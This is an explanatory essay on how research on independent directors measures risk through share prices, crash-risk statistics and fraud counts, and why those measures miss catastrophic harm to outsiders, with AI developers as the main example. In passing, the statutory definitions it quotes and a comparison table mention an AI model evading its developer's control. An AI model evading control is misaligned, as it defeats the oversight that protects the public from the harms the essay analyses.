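# The mismatch between risks measured in board research and catastrophic risk to outsiders

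## Boards, independent directors and how researchers study them

A company's board of directors hires the chief executive, sets the chief executive's pay, approves the largest decisions and replaces the chief executive if things go badly. Shareholders elect the directors. Some directors are insiders, meaning executives of the company, and the rest come from outside. The law requires corporations to have a board, but Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, point out that boards existed before the laws about them and are usually larger than the legal minimum. This suggests that companies benefit from them. A large body of research in economics and finance examines what those benefits are and whether they are greater when outsiders hold most of the seats.

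### The agency problem

In a large company, the owners do not run the business. Thousands of shareholders each hold a small stake, and none of them has much reason to spend weeks checking on the managers when nearly all of the benefit would go to the others. Managers can therefore run the company for themselves rather than for its owners, which economists call the agency problem. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that directors, who manage other people's money, would not watch over it with "the same anxious vigilance" as owners. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means added in 1932 that managers helped pick the people who chose the next directors, and so could "virtually dictate their own successors".

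Inside directors are badly placed to challenge the chief executive because their own careers tend to depend on the chief executive's. Outside directors have less to lose by asking an awkward question or voting for a dismissal. Some evidence suggests that they act on this freedom. In the research that Hermalin and Weisbach survey, chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results when outside directors dominated the board. But outside directors' incentives are mixed, since a professional director can benefit from a reputation for close monitoring or for not making trouble.

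There is also a reasonable case against outside directors, which *Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015) sets out before testing it. Outside directors know less about the business, may rely on one another to do the work, and may not be told what insiders want to keep quiet. They may also be more cautious than insiders, because growth adds little to their pay while a lawsuit can damage their reputation. Critics say this caution hurts shareholders. Someone worried about harm to the public might welcome it, but fear of lawsuits makes directors careful only about things people can sue over.

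### What counts as independent

Stock exchanges have turned the idea into rules. Under the New York Stock Exchange's *Listed Company Manual*, most of a listed company's directors must be independent, and the board must decide that each of them has no material relationship with the company. Some ties disqualify a director automatically. A director is not independent if, within the past three years, he or she worked for the company, had a close relative who was one of its executive officers, or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months, excluding pensions and fees for board work. A director also fails the test if his or her current employer does business with the company worth more than $1 million a year or 2% of the employer's revenues, whichever is greater. Other tests cover ties to the company's auditor and executives who sit on each other's pay committees.

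An independent director is a board member who has no job at the company and no material business or family tie to it beyond the board seat.

Owning shares, even a large number of them, does not by itself disqualify a director, because the exchange's stated concern is "independence from management". This makes sense as a remedy for the agency problem, since the aim is to have somebody on the owners' side. But a director can pass every independence test and still gain from each dollar the company saves on safety.

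Independent directors' duties have a similar focus. Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominating committees. The NYSE advises the pay committee to consider the company's performance and relative shareholder return when it sets a chief executive's long-term rewards. The audit committee must discuss the company's policies on risk assessment and risk management, but it also deals with financial statements, auditors and legal compliance.

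### What researchers measure

Even if independent directors do help, the effect would be hard to detect, because a company's results depend on many other things and, as Hermalin and Weisbach note, most board meetings end without any significant action. Detecting such a small effect requires data on thousands of companies over many years, with an outcome measured the same way for each. Share prices and published accounts meet this requirement, and commercial databases sell both. This, more than any theory of what boards are for, is why board studies (statistical studies that relate the make-up of boards to what later happens at their companies) tend to use outcomes that matter to investors. Studies of boards and risk also use share prices, from which they calculate volatility (how widely a share's returns vary) and crash risk (the tendency of those returns to include sudden large falls).

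In the best-known international study, Fauver and colleagues examined major board reforms in 41 countries between 1990 and 2012. Most of the reforms required or recommended independent directors. The data cover 32,656 firms and 196,016 firm-years, a firm-year being one company in one year. They exclude banks and other financial firms, utilities and very small companies. According to HKUST (2018), the Hong Kong university where two of the four researchers worked, the 41 countries accounted for almost 95% of world stock market value.

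Their outcome was Tobin's q, which compares what investors think a company is worth with what its accounts show:

q = (market value of shares + book value of assets − book value of shareholders' equity) / book value of assets

A hypothetical company has $100 million of assets on its books and owes lenders $60 million, which leaves $40 million for shareholders. If the stock market values its shares at $105 million, then q is (105 + 100 − 40) / 100, or 1.65, the average in the study. A high q means that investors think the company is worth more than the assets on its books, perhaps partly because it is well managed. Harm that the company does to outsiders lowers q only to the extent that investors expect it to cost the company money.

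In the 2015 working paper, q rose by 0.065 after the reforms, or 3.9% of its average. The rise came only on or after the date of each reform, and when the researchers moved that date five years earlier or later, they found no effect at the false date. In the final version, *Board reforms and firm value*, Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017) traced the gain to the independence of boards and audit committees, and found that splitting the jobs of chairman and chief executive did not contribute. Binding rules raised value less than codes that let a company decline to comply if it explained why.

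In the working paper, the gains were mainly in countries with weak legal institutions, and a civil-law system was one of three markers of weakness. In the 2017 version, however, the effects were similar in civil-law and common-law countries.

### Why a plain correlation misleads

A simpler method is to compare the performance of companies with different proportions of independent directors. Researchers did this for years, using accounting profits, Tobin's q and long-run share returns, and Hermalin and Weisbach conclude that there is little sign of any relationship.

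Independent directors may be useful even where studies find no benefit, because companies choose their boards partly in response to how things are going. Companies tend to add independent directors after poor results, while a chief executive with a run of successes has the bargaining power to get a friendlier board. Independent directors are therefore more common at companies with a troubled past, and a comparison across companies makes them look worse than they are. Some researchers tried to correct for past performance and still found no benefit, but such a correction accounts only for the influences they included. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2010) suggests reading many board studies as evidence about both how companies select directors and what those directors then do.

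What researchers need is a change in boards that the companies did not choose.

### The 2003 listing rules

American regulators supplied one. In February 2002, after several prominent corporate failures, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the stock exchanges to review their governance standards. The NYSE and Nasdaq both proposed requiring most directors of a listed company to be independent, under a stricter definition than before. The commission approved the rules on 4 November 2003, in an order published in the Federal Register (2003). Companies had to comply by their first annual meeting after 15 January 2004 or by 31 October 2004, whichever came first, according to CCBJ's *SEC Approves NASDAQ And NYSE Rules Relating To Corporate Governance*. The regulators had shareholders in mind. The commission's chairman said in the press release from the SEC (2003)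 that "investors will recognize significant benefits from these actions".

For researchers the useful thing about these 2003 listing rules is that they forced some companies to change their boards and left others alone, because many already had an independent majority. This allows a difference-in-differences comparison, which sets the change at firms hit by a new rule against the change over the same period at firms that already complied. Here is an invented case, with average Tobin's q for two groups of firms:

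| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that already complied | 1.40 | 1.50 | +0.10 |
| Firms that had to change | 1.60 | 1.76 | +0.16 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.06 |

Somebody who looked only at the first column would see lower value at the firms with independent boards and might decide that independence costs shareholders money. Somebody who followed only the firms that had to change would credit the rule with the full 0.16. But the other firms gained 0.10 without changing anything, perhaps because the whole market went up, and that leaves 0.06 for the rule. In practice researchers get the figure from a regression, which also shows how uncertain it is:

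q = 1.40 + 0.20 × forced + 0.10 × after + 0.06 × (forced × after)

"Forced" is 1 for firms that had to change and 0 for the others, and "after" is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before. The last coefficient is the estimate.

The method assumes what economists call parallel trends, meaning that without the rule, value would have changed by the same amount in both groups of firms. If the firms that had to change would have gained 0.16 anyway, the rule had no effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers can only check whether value in the two groups moved together in the years before it.

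The 2003 rules have weaknesses as an experiment. The exchanges filed their proposals in August and October 2002, so companies had more than a year to rearrange their boards early. The same package also introduced fully independent pay and nominating committees, regular meetings of directors without management, codes of ethics and, at NYSE companies, an internal audit function. A company without an independent majority probably lacked some of these too, so any effect may come from the whole package rather than from the independent directors. Companies in which one holder has more than half the votes were exempt from the majority requirement, so the rules provide little evidence about them.

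### How firm is the 41-country result?

The 41-country study is also a difference-in-differences comparison, but a staggered one, because countries adopted their major reforms at different times between 1998 and 2007. Baker, Larcker and Wang (2022), in *How much should we trust staggered difference-in-differences estimates?*, show that the usual regression is sound when a rule takes effect on a single date, as the 2003 rules more or less did. When dates differ, the regression partly uses countries that have already reformed as the comparison group for those reforming later. If value in the early countries is still rising because of their own reform, the method subtracts that rise from the later countries' gains, which can even give the estimate the wrong sign.

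Baker and colleagues reran the study on its original data. They reproduced the published estimate for the major reforms, a rise in q of 0.096, and got 0.110 without the control variables. They then applied two newer methods that never use already-reformed countries for comparison. Both gave estimates of about 0.06, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. When they used each country's first reform instead, they found a clear gain with one of the methods, but firm value in those countries had been unusually low a few years earlier and was already recovering. They concluded that the effects are "not as robust as initially believed".

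The original team, Fauver, Li and colleagues (2021), responded to an earlier draft of the critique in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value*. They argued that the insignificant results came largely from changes to their data and models that left the tests too weak to detect an effect. When they applied the newer methods in their own way, they still found the gain. Baker and colleagues chose not to examine this reanalysis, which added three countries that had never reformed.

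Outside evidence gives some reason to side with the critics about the method, though not about the answer. In *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, Proserpio (2026) re-estimated 355 staggered difference-in-differences results from two business journals and found that the sign flipped in 25% of comparisons with one newer method and 18% with another. Results disagreed mostly where firms enter and leave the data and where no group stays free of the rule throughout, and both are true of the original 41-country data. Board reforms may well have raised firm value somewhat, but the published figure is probably less certain than it looked in 2017.

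### Harm that never reaches the share price

Even if the original estimate is exactly right, it measures only what shareholders gained. An external harm is a loss to people who neither own the company nor have a contract with it, and that the company does not pay for. If a factory poisons a river and never compensates the people downstream, their loss is an external harm.

The companies that develop advanced AI have overseers, such as directors, safety committee members and trustees, whose job includes preventing harm to the public. The case for making these overseers independent relies on research about boards, which has mostly measured what happens to shareholders. It is unclear how much of that research applies to overseers whose job is to protect everyone else.

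## What board studies mean by risk

When a board study reports that independent directors reduce risk, the researchers have usually calculated risk from the company's share returns. Otherwise, they have probably counted frauds, corrected accounts or fines. The choice of measure determines whose losses can affect the result.

The table illustrates the main share-price measures with invented figures for one company's shares over eight weeks. A regression on these figures shows that the shares move one for one with the market, so the firm-specific part of each return is the share's return minus the market's.

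| Week | Market return (%) | Share return (%) | Firm-specific part (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +3 | +2 |
| 5 | −15 | −16 | −1 |
| 6 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| 7 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 8 | +2 | −7 | −9 |

### Volatility

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns:

σ = √[ Σ(r − r̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Here r is the return in each period, r̄ is the average return and n is the number of periods. For the share returns in the table, σ is 6.8% a week, which researchers call total risk. The same calculation on the last column gives firm-specific risk, 3.8% a week. The rest comes from the market, and the squares of the figures add up:

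σ²(share) = β² × σ²(market) + σ²(firm-specific)

46.84 = 1² × 32.27 + 14.57

β is the amount by which the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%.

Firm-specific volatility counts gains as much as losses, so the 3% rise in week 6 adds as much to it as a 3% fall would have. A drug company whose shares double after a successful trial becomes more volatile without hurting anybody. A company that pollutes a river all year without anyone noticing may have a very steady share price.

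Volatility reflects the risk of loss to shareholders, who may have to sell when the price is low. Even they can ignore much of the firm-specific part if they own shares in several hundred companies, because some firms' gains tend to offset other firms' losses. Chief executives cannot spread their risk this way, because their jobs and reputations depend on a single company.

Pornsit Jiraporn and Sang Mook Lee of Pennsylvania State University tested whether independent directors change volatility and summarized the results in *How Do Independent Directors Affect Corporate Risk-Taking?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They used daily returns and the board changes forced by the 2003 listing rules, which they attribute to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 federal law on corporate governance. Total risk fell by 24.87% and firm-specific risk by 12.60%. They conclude that managers had been taking too much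 risk and that closer monitoring made them take less.

Total risk consists of market risk and firm-specific risk, so if total risk fell by more than firm-specific risk, market risk must have fallen by more still. A board can lower a company's market risk, for example by borrowing less. But the American stock market was also much calmer in the mid-2000s than in 2002, and a calmer market reduces volatility most at companies whose shares move most with it. If many of the companies that had to change their boards were like this, a simple comparison would overstate the effect of independent directors. The firm-specific figure is less affected by this problem and is probably the better guide to their effect.

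The finding has some support. In *How Does Board Structure Affect Customer Concentration?*, Kim and Wei-Ming Lee (2018) also found that total and firm-specific risk fell at companies affected by the American reforms. Their more specific explanation is that these companies removed directors who had business links to major customers, which may have left those customers less able to take advantage of the companies. The effect seems to be the opposite in China, where *Board independence, state ownership and stock return volatility* found that enforcing board independence significantly increased firm risk during the period of state-enterprise reform. That would make sense if managers there had been too cautious to begin with, but it means that independent directors do not always reduce volatility.

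### Crash risk

A share that falls by 9% in one week has the same volatility as one that jumps by 9%, but measures of crash risk distinguish between them. The two standard measures come from *Forecasting Crashes* (Chen, Hong and Stein, 2000), a paper about whether heavy trading predicts lopsided returns, which had nothing to do with boards. *Forecasting Crashes* calls its own use of the word "crashes" "narrow and euphemistic", since the word refers there only to the skew of a share's returns.

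Chen and colleagues used daily returns over six months. Later researchers mostly use weekly returns over a year, according to Habib, Jiang and Hasan (2016), in *Stock price crash risk*, a review of 41 published studies. The first step is a regression that removes the influence of the market:

r(j,t) = α + β₁r(m,t−2) + β₂r(m,t−1) + β₃r(m,t) + β₄r(m,t+1) + β₅r(m,t+2) + ε(j,t)

Here r(j,t) is the return on company j's shares in week t, and r(m,t) is the return on the whole market in the same week. The regression includes the market's returns in the two weeks before and the two weeks after because some shares trade rarely, so their prices do not move in step with the index. The residual ε is what the market's movements leave unexplained. The firm-specific weekly return is then:

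W = ln(1 + ε)

The first measure is the negative coefficient of skewness, or NCSKEW:

NCSKEW = −[ n(n − 1)^(3/2) × ΣW³ ] / [ (n − 1)(n − 2) × (ΣW²)^(3/2) ]

Cubing a return keeps its sign and gives large moves far more weight than small ones. Because of the minus sign at the front, a higher score means a more crash-prone share. The denominator adjusts for how much the share normally moves, so researchers can compare stable shares with volatile ones.

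The last column of the table can stand in for W, because taking the logarithm barely changes numbers this small. Its squares add up to 102. Its cubes add up to −684, of which week 8 alone contributes −729 and the other seven weeks +45. With n = 8:

NCSKEW = −[ 8 × 7^(3/2) × (−684) ] / [ 7 × 6 × 102^(3/2) ] = 2.34

The second measure, down-to-up volatility or DUVOL, compares the size of the movements in bad weeks with the size of those in good weeks. "Down" weeks are those with a firm-specific return below the year's average, and "up" weeks are those above it:

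DUVOL = ln{ [ (n_up − 1) × ΣW²(down) ] / [ (n_down − 1) × ΣW²(up) ] }

The table has two down weeks, 5 and 8, whose squares add up to 82. The squares of the six up weeks add up to 20:

DUVOL = ln[ (5 × 82) / (1 × 20) ] = ln 20.5 = 3.02

Chen and colleagues describe DUVOL as a ratio of standard deviations, but the formula they print uses variances, which gives exactly twice the value. The difference doesn't matter if every study in a comparison uses the same version. DUVOL depends less than NCSKEW on a few extreme days, but the two measures had a correlation of 0.88 in Chen and colleagues' data.

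Reversing every sign in the last column turns the 9% fall into a 9% jump. NCSKEW becomes −2.34 and DUVOL becomes −3.02, while firm-specific volatility stays at 3.8%.

Many studies add a yes-or-no measure, which equals 1 if the share's weekly return was 3.09 or more standard deviations below its average at least once in the year. If returns followed a bell curve, a fall that large would happen in one week out of a thousand, or in about one year out of twenty for a given company. The 9% fall in the table is 2.4 standard deviations below average, so it would not count.

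None of these measures shows how much money anyone lost. If every firm-specific return in the table were a tenth as large, the worst week would be a fall of 0.9% and NCSKEW would still be 2.34. A large, steady company can therefore "crash" on a weekly fall that would be ordinary for a small, volatile one. Habib and colleagues suggest this is one reason several studies find more crashes at large firms, which are less likely to go bankrupt.

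Crash risk is also not a stable feature of a company. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between a company's volatility in one half-year and in the next, but only about 0.05 for NCSKEW, so past skew barely helps predict future skew. This noise makes any effect of boards even harder to detect.

### The theory of hidden bad news

Researchers expect boards to affect crash risk mainly because of a theory that Li Jin and Stewart Myers published in 2006. In their account, good and bad news reach managers in much the same way, but managers announce good news at once and hold back bad news. They do so because bad news threatens their jobs and pay, and perhaps because next quarter may make up for it. The hidden bad news accumulates until there is too much to conceal, and then it all comes out at once. The share price therefore rises in small steps and falls in large ones, which produces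 a high NCSKEW. Directors who insist on accurate accounts should make this hoarding harder.

Suppose a company has bad news worth 1% of its share price in each of nine weeks. If the managers publish it as it arrives, the price falls by about 1% a week. NCSKEW measures departures from the average, so a steady fall does not register as crash risk. If the managers withhold the news until the ninth week, the price falls by about 9% at once and measured crash risk is high. The company ends up worth about the same either way, but the delay hurts people who bought shares before the news came out and benefits those who sold to them.

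So a fall in crash risk may only mean that investors hear about problems sooner. In some versions of the theory, though, concealment also creates losses. Habib and colleagues describe one model in which accounts that record assets at their original cost let a manager continue with a bad project and collect bonuses before anyone can tell what it is worth. In another, managers with share-based pay keep investing in money-losing projects because stopping would reveal that growth is over. Directors who uncovered such projects early would save shareholders money. Managers may also hide a danger to the public, so the idea could matter for AI developers, but crash risk reflects that danger only once investors mark the shares down.

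Competing theories do not require managers to hide anything. Some investors, such as most mutual funds, cannot bet against a share, so when they are pessimistic they stay out of the market and the price does not reflect what they know. If the optimists later start to sell, everyone finds out how little the pessimists are willing to pay, and the price drops sharply. Chen and colleagues designed their measures to test this idea and found, consistent with it, that shares became more crash-prone after an unusual rise in trading. Another explanation is that any large piece of news makes investors nervous, which adds to the fall after bad news and reduces the rise after good news. A board could do little about either mechanism.

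Habib and colleagues found that researchers rely predominantly on the hidden-news account and called for tests of the alternatives. Andreou, Lambertides and Magidou (2022) challenge that account in *A Critique of the Agency Theory Viewpoint of Stock Price Crash Risk*. They show that firm-specific crashes among American companies became more common between 1950 and 2019, rising from 5.5% of firm-years, which is close to the one in twenty that a bell curve would produce. Disclosure rules became stricter and boards more independent over those decades, so crashes should have become rarer if hidden bad news were the main cause. Bhojraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Stock Price Crash Risk*, also re-examine whether crash risk reflects hoarded news or uncertainty unrelated to agency problems. If much of it reflects such uncertainty, crash risk is a poor measure of how well a board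 monitors management.

### What board studies find about crashes

The broadest evidence comes from *Corporate board reforms around the world and stock price crash risk* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2020), which studied firms in 41 economies that passed major board reforms between 1990 and 2012. The reforms were associated with a reduction in crash risk of about 13%, and the effect was stronger at firms that had worse agency problems beforehand. The analysis suggests that crash risk fell because accounts became more transparent and investment decisions improved, as the hidden-news theory predicts. But countries adopted the reforms at different times, so the 13% estimate warrants the same caution as the effect on firm value that Baker and colleagues rechecked.

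Lawrence, Nguyen and Wick (2025), in *Stock crash risk and the independent board leadership structure*, found significantly lower crash risk at companies where an independent director chairs the board, especially where the need for monitoring was high. These companies also put more financial experts on their audit committees, corrected their published accounts less often and surprised investors with bad earnings less often. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after a crash. These differences suggest better financial oversight. But companies usually decide for themselves who chairs the board, so those that choose an independent chair may differ in other ways.

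Studies disagree about whether stock price crashes are less likely when directors have a financial stake in the company. *Corporate Governance and Stock Price Crashes* (Andreou, Antoniou and colleagues, 2012) found fewer crashes where more of the audit committee was independent, but more crashes where more directors owned shares. *Skin in the Game* (Tan and colleagues) found nearly the opposite about ownership. In 5,026 firm-years of American data from 2008 to 2021, crash risk was 26% to 28% lower for each standard-deviation increase in the proportion of outside directors' pay that came as shares and options. The paper also examined the effects of a 2012 Delaware court ruling that exposed directors' pay to closer scrutiny. Companies incorporated there responded by paying directors more in equity, and their crash risk fell more than that of companies incorporated elsewhere.

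The ruling makes Tan's result more persuasive than a plain correlation, though it may also have changed other things about Delaware boards. Any effect, however, would come from directors losing money when the shares fall. That gives them a stronger reason to prevent a collapse in the share price, but no extra reason to prevent harm that doesn't affect the price. Tan writes of reducing the risk of "catastrophic stock price declines", meaning catastrophes for shareholders.

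### When every share falls at once

Shareholders' worst week in the table is week 5, when they lost 16% of their money, more than twice as much as in week 8. That loss enters NCSKEW as a fall of only 1% because the market fell by 15% that week and the regression, in the words of Andreou, Antoniou and their co-authors, "removes market-wide return movements".

This makes sense for judging one company's board, since no board can prevent a recession. But suppose the company caused the market's fall, for example because its software failed and shut down banks and power stations across the country. The regression doesn't account for the cause, so it attributes the 15% to the market for every company, including the one responsible. Only the extra 1% counts towards that company's crash risk score, which would have been higher if the failure had harmed only the company itself.

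The regression removes market-wide movements, which include many of the worst falls. Chen and colleagues note that nine of the ten largest one-day moves in the S&P 500 index between 1947 and 2000 were falls, including a drop of 20.47% on 19 October 1987. In their data, market returns were negatively skewed, while the returns of individual shares were positively skewed on average. Researchers who study crash risk at companies treat whole-market crashes as a separate subject, and Habib and colleagues exclude such crashes from their review.

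A difference-in-differences study can miss the effect of a disaster even when it measures total volatility, which includes market-wide movements. If the disaster raises the volatility of both groups' shares by the same amount, the comparison subtracts that increase.

Researchers can also estimate crash risk from option prices. A put option pays out when a share falls below a set price, so it works like insurance for shareholders. Habib and colleagues describe a measure that compares the volatility implied by the price of puts that pay out only after a substantial fall with the volatility implied by calls whose set price is near the current share price. The gap widens when investors fear a collapse, whether the cause is the company or the whole economy, but it reflects only what they will pay to protect their own money.

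### Fraud and misconduct

The victims in most research on fraud are investors, although this research seems closer to the subject of public harm because fraud has victims and breaks the law. A well-known estimate by Alexander Dyck and colleagues is that corporate fraud destroys 1.7% of the value of American shares each year, or $744 billion in 2020.

François Neville, Kris Byron, Corinne Post and Andrew Ward carried out the largest review of whether independent directors prevent misconduct. Their meta-analysis, which averages results across studies, covers 135 studies of nearly 80,000 firms in more than 20 countries. White reports in *Study: Board Independence Protects Firms from Corporate Misconduct* that companies had less misconduct if they had more independent boards or separated the jobs of chief executive and chair. Both links were weaker in countries with widespread corruption. An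 independent audit committee had the strongest link with less misconduct, and this held whatever the level of corruption.

The researchers also found that the link between board independence and misconduct is about twice as large as the one others had found with company performance. But Hermalin and Weisbach saw little sign of any link with performance, so a link twice as large could still be weak. Averaging many correlations also doesn't correct for the fact that companies choose their own directors.

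The meta-analysis defines misconduct broadly, to include acts that deceive or swindle investors "or other key stakeholders", whether or not they are illegal. White's examples range from accounting fraud to breaches of regulations and price-fixing. But the research available to combine is narrower. *Internal Governance Mechanisms and Corporate Misconduct* (Eugster, Kowalewski and Spiewanowski, 2022) notes that earlier studies typically looked at a single type of misconduct, such as accounting or securities violations. It is therefore not surprising that the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, mattered most. One of the four researchers gives much the same explanation in a summary for Lehigh University, which describes the audit committee as examining the company's books and the board as protecting shareholders from self-interested managers.

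Eugster and colleagues used a wider definition and found more misconduct, not less, at companies with a higher proportion of independent directors. The result held in their additional tests. They matched 2,844 American companies outside the financial sector to Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties maintained by the non-profit Good Jobs First. Most of the violations concerned safety, employment or the environment.

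The study does not establish that independent directors cause violations, because it has no forced change in board composition to examine and dates each violation by the penalty, which may come years after the offence. A company could break the law, appoint independent directors in response and then pay the fine. The data also omit offences the authorities never discovered. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that directors who prevent accounting fraud also prevent other offences. The study also found that companies with more women on their boards had fewer environmental, safety and financial violations but more employment and health-related ones, so even within one dataset the direction of the association can depend on the type of misconduct.

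The database covers harm to workers and the public, but the study measures that harm by the number of penalties and the amount the company paid. Eugster and colleagues describe the amount as direct damage to shareholders, because fines reduce the cash available to them. They also say the 2015 Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal cost shareholders billions of dollars, a figure that does not include the harm to people who breathed the exhaust.

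### Excessive for whom

According to Jiraporn and Lee, an important part of a board's job is to make sure that the company takes the level of risk that is "optimal for shareholders". This shareholder optimum is the amount of risk, or of spending on safety, that is best for the company's owners, and it may differ from the amount that is best for society. Board studies call risk excessive when it is above the shareholder optimum.

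Managers can take less risk than is best for shareholders, or more. Suppose a company can follow a cautious strategy worth $100 million to its shareholders on average, a moderate one worth $120 million or a bold one worth $105 million. A chief executive who fears losing the job if the company fails may prefer the cautious strategy. Another, whose bonus depends on a sharp rise in the share price, may prefer the bold one. Directors who serve the shareholders will push both towards the moderate strategy, which means raising risk in the first case and lowering it in the second. If the moderate strategy carries some chance of a chemical leak whose victims would never receive compensation, it is still worth $120 million to shareholders, so the directors will still favour it.

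There is evidence of boards increasing risk. Chatjuthamard, Kijkasiwat and colleagues (2023), in *Customer concentration, managerial risk aversion, and independent directors*, used the same American reforms to study how much companies depend on a few big customers. Such dependence can be profitable, but it is risky because losing one customer can be a disaster. An independent majority on the board raised customer concentration by 12.98% to 32.43%. The researchers think managers had been avoiding large customers to protect themselves, so they see the increase as bringing companies "closer to the level consistent with shareholder wealth maximization" rather than as a failure of oversight.

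Jiraporn and Sang Mook Lee, two of the four researchers on that study, have therefore found that the same reforms made share prices less volatile and companies more dependent on a few customers, and they interpret both changes as improvements for shareholders. The two findings are compatible, since managers can be reckless about some things and timid about others. But if both a rise and a fall in risk can count as a move towards the optimum, the direction of the change cannot show where the optimum is. The researchers would need separate evidence for that, such as a rise in the value of the same companies.

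Studies disagree even on the direction of the effect. Kim and Lee, studying the same reforms, found that affected companies became less dependent on their major customers. When the proportion of directors with links to those customers fell by one standard deviation, the share of sales going to major customers fell by 11.80%. Some of the disagreement may arise because Kim and Lee examined the departure of particular directors, while the other study examined the effect of an independent majority.

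The best outcome for shareholders can include breaking the law. Eugster and colleagues expected better governance to reduce violations in general, but allowed for exceptions because shareholders' interests may partly justify some of them. If a safety measure costs $5 million, and going without it would lead to an average of $1 million in fines and lost business, a board that cares only about shareholders' money will skip it.

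## What makes a risk catastrophic and external

People often call the danger from advanced AI a low-probability, high-impact risk to society. The phrase combines three properties that can vary separately: who bears the harm, how large it is and how likely it is. Here is how five kinds of disaster compare:

| Example | Who bears most of the harm | How large it can be | How likely it is |
|---|---|---|---|
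| Accounting fraud | People who own or buy the shares | Up to the value of the company | Fairly common |
| Fatal factory accident | Workers, sometimes neighbours | Usually within the company's means | Rare at one plant, common across a country |
| Slow pollution | Neighbours | Small each day, large over decades | Nearly certain while it continues |
| Engineered pandemic | People anywhere | Millions of deaths | No confirmed case; estimates vary |
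| Loss of control of an AI system | People anywhere, including the owners | From a minor break-in to the deaths of most people | Small incidents have happened; experts disagree about large ones |

Accounting fraud mainly hurts shareholders, but a factory accident is harder to classify. Injuries to workers are not external harm in the strict sense, because workers have contracts with the company. In principle, they can ask for higher pay to do a dangerous job if they know about the danger. If the accident sends poisonous gas into nearby houses, as happened at Bhopal in India in 1984, most of the victims have no such contract.

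Slow pollution, such as DuPont's release of a toxic chemical from a plant in West Virginia, is external but hardly a matter of chance. The company knows that the waste is going into the river, but not whether it will ever have to pay.

Sometimes a company doesn't pay for an external harm because nobody makes it, perhaps because the source is hard to prove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. In other cases the company owes the money but does not have it. A catastrophic external risk is the chance, high or low, of an external harm so large that the company could not pay for it. Better evidence and faster courts would help with the first problem but not the second.

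### Where the law draws the line

American states have begun to define catastrophic AI risk in law, and they have largely settled on one definition. California's came first, in a September 2025 act known as SB 53. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, catastrophic risk means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

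- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The act excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, risks from lawful activity by the federal government, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

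New York's RAISE Act originally used a different threshold. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text repeats California's definition almost word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026). Illinois has a "virtually identical" definition in a law that takes effect the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

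The number 50 has no special scientific basis. An earlier draft of SB 53, which a committee of the California State Assembly analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people.

These laws set a minimum size for the harm but don't specify who must bear it. Fifty-one injured employees of the developer would count, and so would $1 billion of damage to the developer's own property. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the laws set no minimum probability. Because the harm must come from a single incident, they leave out losses that build up gradually, such as thousands of separate small frauds.

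The threshold is also the same for every company, regardless of how much it can pay. Many of the obligations apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 billion bill might bankrupt the smallest of these, but it is only 0.2% of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Some companies could therefore pay in full for a disaster that the statutes define as catastrophic.

The statutes also don't make developers pay for the harm that the laws define. They mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine in New York and Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that California has no safety standard that a model must meet before release. After a disaster, victims would have to rely mostly on ordinary lawsuits, and the amount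 owners could lose in them depends on limited liability.

### Limited liability as a cap

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, whatever harm the company does. Someone who owns $1,000 of shares in a company that owes its victims billions can lose the $1,000, but the victims cannot take his or her house. For all the shareholders together:

shareholders' loss = min(D, V)

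Here D is what the company must pay and V is what the company is worth to its shareholders.

Suppose an AI developer is worth $500 billion. It can release a new model that will bring in a gain of $20 billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model will do $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. Assume that the courts would order the company to pay for all of it. In billions of dollars, the expected results are:

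Shareholders: 20 − 0.01 × min(10,000, 500) = 20 − 5 = +15

Society: 20 − 0.01 × 10,000 = 20 − 100 = −80

(If the disaster also wiped out the $20 billion gain, the shareholders' figure would be $14.8 billion.) Outsiders face an expected harm of $100 billion and can recover at most $5 billion, so they are $95 billion worse off. After counting the shareholders' $15 billion gain, society loses $80 billion. Directors who served the shareholders perfectly would still approve the release.

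The next table changes only the size of the harm:

| Harm if the disaster happens | Shareholders' expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| $500 billion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $2 trillion | $15 billion | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $15 billion | −$80 billion |

The company can pay for up to $500 billion in damage, so within that limit its shareholders have the same interest as everyone else in avoiding harm. Above that amount, a larger disaster costs shareholders nothing extra.

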